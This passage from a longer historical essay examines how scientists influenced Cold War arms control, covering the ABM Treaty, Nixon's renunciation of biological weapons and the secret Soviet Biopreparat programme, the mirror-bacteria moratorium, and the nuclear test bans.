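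Doty's group met in Moscow that December, and its confidential record survives as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Doty said each side would assume the worst about the other's new weapons and overreact. George Rathjens, another American, confirmed that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads to counter Soviet defences. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet weapons engineer, replied that designers would go on improving missiles whatever happened with defences, though he conceded that defences could affect how many were built. His colleague Aleksandr Shchukin said that a defence thin enough not to upset the balance would be a "cobweb", useless against an attack.

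The Soviet scientists were pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offence and defence together. They thought the Americans had changed their minds, and Wiesner partly agreed, saying that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to think through the effects of ABMs. Millionshchikov was still not ready to take the matter to his government. He said that if he recommended it to a Soviet leader, he would have to answer questions like a student in an examination, and he did not yet have the answers. He and Doty drew up a list of questions for further study.

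In August 1967 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American official that diplomats struggled to argue for an agreement because opponents could make technical claims that the diplomats were unable to dispute. According to the memorandum, released by the National Security Archive (1967), he clearly meant the Soviet military. His remark suggests how senior scientists could have been useful in Moscow, since they could dispute such claims.

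### Sentinel, Safeguard and the Senate

The American government was also divided. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records missile defence as one of five major issues on which McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed. McNamara's draft memorandum to Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), listed the pressures to build a missile defence: faster Soviet missile deployment, a Soviet defence under construction around Moscow, and a Chinese test of a nuclear-armed missile.

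Johnson called in past and present science advisers, including Wiesner and Herbert York, who had become an arms control advocate after directing Teller's laboratory. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists them beside the Joint Chiefs. York later recalled that none of the scientists supported a defence against a full Soviet attack. Johnson still approved a thin system, Sentinel, which McNamara announced in September 1967 as protection against China. Ruina told the Moscow meeting that Soviet policy had a lot to do with the decision, because opponents could hardly argue that the United States should forgo what the Soviet Union was building.

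After losing the argument in private, the advisers made their case publicly, which Oppenheimer's committee had never done. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat Sentinel with decoys and other simple tricks. A year later Bethe, York and other former insiders testified against missile defence before a Senate subcommittee. Officials could not dismiss them as amateurs because they knew the secret work so well.

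The Army helped the scientists who opposed the system by choosing sites near large cities. Residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their neighbourhoods, and physicists from Argonne National Laboratory helped to organise the protests near Chicago. Many residents cared more about accidents and property values than about the strategic balance. Their objections still gave senators a local reason to oppose the system, although defence spending usually creates local support for weapons.

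In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would first protect missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. The change addressed suburban objections and part of the scientists' argument, since protecting missiles helps a country strike back while protecting cities may tempt it to strike first. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter testified for Safeguard and accused its critics of miscalculating how many American missiles would survive an attack. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely agreed with him.

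On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, that would have stopped Safeguard. The tie defeated the amendment, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew added his vote against it. A milder amendment failed by two votes the same day. The Senate had come within one vote of cancelling a major weapon that the president wanted. The next year the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to pay for the part of Safeguard meant to shield the country as a whole.

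The campaign's influence is clearer in Washington than in Moscow. Without the scientists and the suburban protests, the Army would probably have started building Sentinel near American cities in 1969. The Vietnam War helped by making Congress more suspicious of the Pentagon, but it does not explain why senators singled out this weapon.

### Why Moscow signed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and radars, so neither had to admit inspectors. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which partly met Kosygin's demand that limits cover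 offensive weapons too.

Academic accounts give the scientists much of the credit but emphasize different steps. Adler places the decisive step in Washington, where the government adopted the experts' ideas as its negotiating position and so planted what he calls the seed of the ABM regime. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) drew on records that nobody had systematically examined before. He concluded that Pugwash and the Doty group radically changed the Soviet leadership's position, and that the smaller Doty group was needed because the Pugwash conferences alone could not do this. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Soviet scientists could have carried the argument to their leaders.

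The evidence is best for the claim that Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds, and it gets weaker from there to the final decision.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash produced the idea | American scientists arrived with it | None |
| Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds | Recollections of Millionshchikov before and after private talks in 1964; a later letter from Soviet scientists | Fairly strong |
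| Those scientists would not have changed their minds anyway | They had few other contacts, but some Soviet critics reached the same view by reading and reflection | Weak to moderate |
| They persuaded their leaders | Good access and high standing, but hardly any record of what they said | Weak |
| The leaders signed because of it | Other motives could explain the decision | Unsettled |

The evidence for even the second step is mixed. Two Americans who met Millionshchikov in 1964 thought that he had changed his mind by the end of the year, yet in December 1967 he still defended the old Soviet objection and congratulated the Americans on changing theirs. Soviet scientists wrote the letter in the 1980s because they were alarmed by President Reagan's plan for a new missile defence. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*, they recalled that American physicists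 had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. They wanted American physicists to make that argument again, so they had a reason to be generous about its earlier influence.

Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with helping to produce six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Evangelista found this claim in a September 1972 draft report to the Academy's governing body. The report is useful evidence because it was not written for foreigners, but Millionshchikov headed the delegation and had good reason to claim results from fifteen years of foreign conferences. At the 1967 meeting, another Soviet member, Aleksandr Vinogradov, had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

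Evidence of what Soviet leaders heard in private is missing. Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, knew the Pugwash scientists and later argued before the leadership for a strategy of deterrence. Soviet officials sat in on the Doty group in 1967. But Matthew Evangelista said while writing his book that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to an interviewer's notes (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, 1994).

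Soviet leaders had several other reasons to sign. The defence of Moscow was expensive and worked badly, and engineers had built only half of the 128 planned launchers. Brezhnev wanted an agreement with the United States for its own sake, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missile launchers than the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Soviet leaders also had reason to seek limits on Safeguard, since American radars and computers were better. If Safeguard was the main reason they signed, the scientists who nearly stopped it in 1969 could have deprived the United States of its best bargaining chip. In 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to defending its capital, and the Soviet side quickly accepted the offer, which would have let it keep what it had already built.

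How much the scientists mattered depends on whether Soviet leaders still hoped that missile defence would work. If all their technical advisers had given up on it, the leaders had nothing to lose from a treaty and would have signed regardless of their views on stability. If some advisers were still optimistic, the leaders needed a reason to forgo a promising weapon, and the scientists had supplied one. Surviving records fit both versions about equally well, so the treaty is not a proven success for Track 2 dialogue, especially as Soviet leaders heard the same argument directly from American officials. The chance that Pugwash was decisive in Moscow is probably well below half. Its scientists more likely helped the Soviet government to agree sooner, and to stricter limits, than it otherwise would have. Even that would be a good return on the money spent on a few conferences and air fares, but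 donors should not expect it from a typical dialogue, because Pugwash is famous for apparently having worked and is therefore not a representative case.

### Missiles with several warheads

The treaty did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which American officials had justified as a response to missile defence. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970, two years before the treaty.

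MIRVs had supporters almost everywhere in the defence establishment. The Air Force wanted them to cover more Soviet targets after McNamara had capped its Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and the Navy wanted them for its submarines. The weapons laboratories got new warheads to design. McNamara liked them too, because they gave him a cheap reply to Soviet defences and a way to refuse the Air Force more missiles. They compensated the Air Force for his cap on launchers but undid much of the cap's benefit.

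In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a halt to MIRV testing by both sides. Nixon's negotiators then proposed a ban that required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviets offered a ban on production that allowed testing, so that they could catch up. Neither government seems to have tried very hard to reach an agreement. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office before that year's summit, predicted complaints that the treaty had done nothing to reduce future offensive threats.

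The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and both countries' stocks of long-range warheads more than doubled during the decade. Blagonravov had been largely right in 1967. Once MIRVs had programmes and budgets, limiting the defences they were supposed to defeat did not stop them. American war plans still called for massive opening attacks on even the small defence that Moscow kept, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Kissinger, who had been in Doty's group when Rathjens explained the link between defences and MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world full of MIRVs.

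The treaty probably prevented some construction, but less than its admirers suppose, because neither country had a workable plan to stop a full attack by the other. The United States completed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day.

### Did the advisers serve the arms makers?

The historian Benjamin Wilson thinks the arms control scientists did more to protect the arms race than to restrain it. His book *Strange Stability* (2025) argues that they were never the independent critics they appeared to be, because they worked for the institutions and contractors that built the weapons. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises him as saying that they had a financial incentive to escalate. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he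 says less bluntly that the scientists used ideas of stability flexibly, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons, and always supported more weapons research. They also put great effort into arguing that disarmament would be unstable and impossible to verify, which he calls very convenient for their employers.

The Moscow record supports part of Wilson's account. Doty told the Soviet scientists that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good government contacts. He also dismissed the idea that general disarmament would be a useful way to tackle the arms race in that decade. MIRVs fit Wilson's account even better, since the argument against missile defence became a reason to build more warheads.

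But the advisers often opposed what the contractors wanted. Wiesner, York and Bethe publicly fought Safeguard, which was worth billions of dollars. At the Moscow meeting Wiesner still favoured cutting each side to between 100 and 200 missiles, when the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers. He would not have suggested that if he had wanted to keep the arsenals large. Disarmament was also hard to verify, even if that was a convenient argument. The Soviet historian Vladimir Khvostov told the same meeting that the first stage of any reductions should involve no inspection.

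Wilson is most persuasive about what the advisers left unexamined. They had access because officials trusted them, and they kept that trust partly by treating research on new weapons as normal. But this does not show that they could have achieved radical disarmament by asking for it. Kosygin called for renouncing all nuclear weapons in 1967 while his government was rapidly building more.

### After the treaty

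President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001, and it ended in June 2002. His advisers wanted a defence against a few missiles from North Korea or Iraq and regarded the treaty as a Cold War relic. A briefing book from the National Security Archive notes that they openly admitted their plans would break it, while Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, still saw it as a source of stability. Opponents of the treaty had long denied that ending it would make war more likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, for example, denied this while proposing joint defences with Russia.

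For some years they seemed to be right. Russia and the United States kept cutting their long-range warheads, and the 44 interceptors the United States installed in Alaska and California were too few to threaten Russia's ability to strike back. But in 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from Russia and China as well as smaller powers. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the 1972 treaty would have banned. Trump put the cost at $175 billion, and by 2026 Congress had provided roughly $24 billion. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, ending the legal cap on the warheads Russia could add in response.

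## Biological weapons: American renunciation and the secret Soviet programme

In 1963 Paul Doty, who led the American side of the study group that discussed missile defence with Soviet scientists, drew the biologist Matthew Meselson into arms control by recommending him for a summer job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. By November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Meselson was a leading scientific critic of them and a friend of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. In 1972 the United States signed an international treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

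### Cheap weapons and a powerful friend

The agency wanted Meselson to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building with false windows and said the Army made anthrax spores there in a 10,000-gallon tank. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

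Meselson thought the best reason for the United States to give up biological weapons was that weaker states could copy them. The United States could afford a large nuclear arsenal and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping mass killing expensive. If American scientists worked out how to do it cheaply, other countries would use their methods. Oppenheimer's committee had been unable to explain why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint on the hydrogen bomb. Meselson's argument did not depend on the Soviet Union following, because it held even if the Soviets kept their biological weapons.

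For several years Meselson's papers had little effect. He also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). His prospects improved when Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, because Meselson knew Kissinger well from Harvard. They had eaten lunch in the same kitchen, attended the same arms control seminar and complained to each other about the university during their divorces. Shortly before Nixon took office, they met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

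Meselson also sent Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal organism from space. The Meselson Archive at Harvard lists Kissinger's thank-you letter, dated 23 June 1969. It also lists a January letter in which Meselson turned down a post in the new administration, which left him free to testify and lobby.

### The review of 1969

In March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted off the range and killed thousands of sheep. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Neither involved germs, but both officials and critics spoke of chemical and biological warfare together as "CBW". Jonathan Tucker, reviewing a history of the American programme in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), doubts that the sheep deaths explain Nixon's decision. He finds it more plausible that defence planners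 feared hostile poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", which was essentially Meselson's argument.

Public anger helps explain the timing. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Kissinger for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. The U.S. Senate's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969) records Meselson's testimony to senators on the same day. Kissinger's staff had also wanted a review, and it began on 28 May.

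Outside scientists tried to influence the government's study of biological weapons. In July Doty and Meselson chaired a meeting of 29 people at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, including Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff. The president of the Salk Institute sent Kissinger a summary (Slater, 1969). The group thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, and was interested in a proposal that the United States renounce them unilaterally. Kissinger replied politely that the study was well under way.

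The case against germ weapons met little resistance inside the government. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. The president's science advisers had recommended giving up all offensive work and destroying the stocks. By mid-November Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. The National Security Council met on 18 November, and a week later Nixon renounced every kind of biological warfare.

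The armed services had little reason to fight for these weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack. No service had built a major command or many careers around them, as the Air Force had around missiles. The Army also kept its nerve gas and its defensive research. Laird had insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons separately, and the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the term "CBW". The separation presumably protected chemical weapons from the disgust people felt at germs. Nixon later turned much of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre, which in effect compensated the laboratory and its town.

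Judging by these papers, the Pentagon's review mattered more than outside advice. Laird asked for the review himself, and the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces a handwritten note in which he reminded an aide that he was "most interested in it". Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement to ask whether his paper had helped. Kissinger said that it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together, and that working quietly had made it hard to mobilise objections. But the paper Meselson had sent during the review was about the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war that the United States had not ratified. His claim to have put the cheapness argument to Kissinger before November rests mainly on his own memory.

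Nixon would probably have given up germ weapons within a year or two even without Meselson. Pressure from critics outside government, including Meselson, made Laird want a review, and officials then reached a conclusion that suited the Pentagon. In the same months that he lobbied Kissinger on germ weapons, Meselson also pressed him to stop the use of tear gas in Vietnam, where American forces were spreading about 100 tons a month. Kissinger told him that no major decision was possible until the war was over. Advocates had good arguments and good access on both issues, but they lost on tear gas because the services cared about keeping it.

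### The toxins decision

Meselson has a stronger claim to have changed policy on toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon's November decision left unclear whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, which made people temporarily ill, was worth further research. They still wanted to keep the right to all toxins because, Meselson told Statecraft, they feared the precedent a ban would set.

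In January 1970 he sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, which argued that toxins were less effective than nerve gas against soldiers because they do not pass through the skin, so a mask is enough protection. But they might kill unprotected civilians over large areas at low cost, and so tempt countries without nuclear weapons. The last part, on Nixon's credibility, quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that he could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

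Meselson says that Kissinger recommended a compromise that would let the Army keep toxins made chemically, without living organisms. Nixon instead gave up all toxin weapons in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the passage on credibility had mattered to the president. This is a second-hand memory more than fifty years old, and the State Department also wanted a complete ban. But Guhin had copied the line about botulism into a summary for Kissinger days before the decision, so the argument did reach the White House. Little was at stake, though, because hardly anyone in the government wanted the weapons.

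### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and the American decision made agreement easier. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and amounts they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes.

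The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Verification would have been hard even with inspectors, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks. Growing anthrax also produces no signal that can be detected from abroad, unlike an underground nuclear explosion, whose seismic waves later allowed private scientists to help with verification. American officials could accept the lack of verification because they had already decided that the weapons were not worth having.

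Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s, and Meselson joined the American delegation for one meeting. He blames the drug industry's trade association for assuming, without asking its members, that inspections would harm them. The head of Merck told him that the company would welcome verification, but by then the United States had pulled out. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it doubted the inspections would catch cheats and that they would put defensive research and business secrets at risk.

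### Ovchinnikov's offer

Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, at first with microbes found in nature. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Around 1970 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that the new science of altering genes could produce better weapons, and that the country could not risk being left behind. He and his allies in the armed forces, including General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the programme, persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

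The weapons programme paid for new institutes, imported equipment and thousands of scientific jobs. Ovchinnikov rose to vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and candidate member of the party's Central Committee. The officers gained laboratories and a larger mission. In April 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a top-secret programme called Ferment, which used genetic engineering to make strains that had never existed in nature.

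Most of what outsiders know comes from defectors and from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of nearly 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who drew on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their finding that the great expansion was beginning just as Moscow signed the convention. A review of the book, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, puts the number of employees at up to 65,000, though some of them worked on ordinary drugs and vaccines.

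Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief until 1992, gave a similar total of about 60,000 in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He dates the turning point to 1973, after the convention, whereas a summary of Zilinskas (2016), in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*, dates the secret decision to between 1969 and 1971. Alibek also describes preparations to load long-range missiles with plague and smallpox, and research on combining smallpox with other viruses. Leitenberg and Zilinskas are more doubtful about how much of the genetic work produced usable weapons. Their caution seems right where Alibek reports what he heard from others, but he is a valuable witness to the laboratories he ran.

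### "The other side is doing so"

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the American renunciation. They thought it was a trick and expected to find a hidden programme like their own. Soviet propaganda may have made this easier to believe. Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), recounts how Moscow began in 1949 to make false accusations that the United States was waging germ warfare, and continued for decades.

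American intelligence agencies used double agents, including a Soviet general, Dmitri Polyakov, to pass Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret programme. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax programme. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order.

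In his toxins paper, Meselson had predicted that a convincing renunciation would deprive advocates of germ weapons abroad of the "time-honored argument" that the other side was making them. False reports from American agents made that argument available again. This was an unusual form of threat inflation, because the agents exaggerated their own country's strength, whereas in the missile gap the Air Force had exaggerated the enemy's. The reports cannot fully explain the Soviet programme, however, because if Zilinskas's dates are right, Ovchinnikov and his allies had won their case before the reports arrived.

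### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson found their explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the research that traced the deaths to a plume of spores from the plant. If a scientist with his contacts in Moscow could be wrong for so long, private exchanges were a poor way of checking compliance with the convention.

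Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, was the first high-level insider to reveal the programme. The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two sides began visiting each other's sites in 1991. Alibek toured the old American facilities that December, found them abandoned or converted, and concluded that the United States had told the truth. He defected the next year.

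In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed, and in April he ordered an end to it. His decree "was, however, not obeyed", according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who are quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Biopreparat's managers and the military had already resisted Gorbachev. Even the head of state had trouble controlling the people who benefited from the programme.

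### Was the United States right to stop?

Meselson could meet officials in Washington, testify to senators and help organise a petition. Nobody could do this against Biopreparat, because the public did not know it existed and Soviet scientists who objected risked prison. In the dispute over missile defence, Soviet scientists may have taken an argument for restraint to their leaders, but Ovchinnikov used the same kind of access to ask for weapons. Advocates in an open state therefore cannot count on reaching the people who benefit from a closed rival's weapons programme, even if they succeed at home. In this case, defectors and pressure from other governments did more than scientific contacts, and they began to work only once Gorbachev was relaxing controls.

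Soviet cheating does not show that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. In the worked example at the start, restraint was worth nothing to a state whose rival built the weapon. But the United States could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and by stopping its programme it avoided teaching poorer countries a cheap way to kill. If restraint against a cheating rival was therefore worth 2.5, against 2 for building, and all the other numbers are unchanged, restraint is the better choice for a leader who ignores domestic beneficiaries, however likely the rival is to cheat. It remains at least as good as building until the weight given to those beneficiaries, *w*, passes 0.25. At 0.5, the leader would again have to be certain that the rival was not cheating. Meselson's argument therefore worked best for a weapon that few people in the Pentagon wanted.

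Critics can fairly say that the treaty encouraged complacency and that American intelligence took too long to grasp the size of the Soviet effort. But Nixon had kept defensive research, and more anthrax at Fort Detrick would not have immunised anyone. Meselson argued in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the threat would be much greater if the United States had gone on developing biological weapons. He has an interest in saying so, and the treaty did not stop Iraq, which had signed it, from filling bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Still, few states have tried to develop biological weapons since, and Western governments could press Gorbachev and Yeltsin over Soviet violations only because Moscow had signed the treaty.

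### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are now trying to stop a biological danger, mirror bacteria, before any government has a programme to defend. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape and might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

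Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should, unless convincing evidence appeared that it would be safe, and they also published a 299-page technical report. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a lead author, had been a principal investigator on a grant for that purpose. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant, which the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019, at $3 million. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, though progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing them closer.

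The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has organised meetings in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* names the fund as the convener but does not name its donors. The columnist credits the scientists with a moratorium that has held, and thinks it depended on five conditions. The community was small, the pioneers were willing to give up their own work, no commercial money had arrived, no state had staked its position on being first, and the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable. The account is plausible, but the moratorium has hardly been tested, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now. The scientists' clearest achievement so far is that several of the people most likely to build one now oppose doing so.

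By late 2026 official bodies had issued warnings but no binding ban. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic, according to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. British government advisers stressed the uncertainty, noting that mirror bacteria's reversed structure might also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. On 28 September scientists and regulators met at the National University of Singapore. US government documents on dangerous research had begun to mention mirror organisms. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban in September, but gave no outcome.

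*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, in Homeland Security News Wire, summarises a strategy that RAND published in July 2026. RAND advises the United States to approach China first and work openly, because secrecy would be destabilising and an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The history of Biopreparat supports that advice. RAND also warns that some government might come to see mirror life as a weapon it could control.

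Industry could become another beneficiary. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs, so most scientists want research on them to stay legal. The hard case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell. A limit on mirror ribosomes would be easier to win now than after drug companies come to depend on them.

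## Nuclear testing: protest, private seismologists and the weapons laboratories

Nuclear tests, unlike work on germ weapons, left traces that outsiders could measure. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fallout drifted over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew later died. Opponents of testing won a treaty against tests above ground in 1963. A treaty against all tests followed in 1996 but has still not come into force.

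### Fallout and the price of the 1963 treaty

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, calculated that the US government had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. Newspapers took up his findings (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban on testing. Two thousand American scientists signed within two weeks, and within a few months it had 11,000 signatures worldwide. In St Louis, researchers collected children's baby teeth and measured their levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone. The results could alarm even parents who did not follow the debate about Soviet missiles.

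Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, told President Eisenhower in June 1957 that more tests would let them build bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower still joined a Soviet moratorium on testing the next year. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban because seismometers did not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders feared spying and would accept only two or three visits a year. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev suggested a ban that left out underground tests, which the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, calls a surprising response. This narrower ban did not require inspectors, and the two governments agreed on a text after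 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Leaving out underground tests suited the American military too. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* records that in June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that a complete ban was incompatible with national security unless it came with adequate inspections and allowed tests too small to detect. They supported the partial treaty after Kennedy accepted four "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of Soviet tests. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission then testified for the treaty, as Time reported. The Senate approved it in September by 80 to 19.

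| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |

These figures understate the number of explosions. Norris and Cochran explain in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* that both governments count several underground blasts as one test if they all take place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres wide. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. It conducted two thirds of all its tests after 1963.

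The treaty therefore protected people's health but did little to slow the race. The National Security Archive calls it a significant public health success and notes that it made underground tests routine. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, calls it an environmental treaty. Protest was not the only cause of the treaty, because both leaders wanted some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But without the alarm about fallout, Kennedy would have had much less to gain from a treaty that let weapons development continue. Most of the protest ended once the fallout stopped.

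### The freeze and Reagan's missile shield

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her "freeze" became a mass movement after officials in Ronald Reagan's new administration talked about fighting a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but Reagan continued his build-up. Campaigners then put more effort into a ban on tests, which Congress could impose by refusing to fund them.

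In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based missile defence. Von Hippel sees the plan as partly a response to the freeze movement. American physicists attacked it much as they had attacked Sentinel, and by May 1986 some 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse funding from it. President Clinton cancelled it in 1993. Gronlund gives the physicists much of the credit for the cancellation, though the Soviet Union no longer existed by then.

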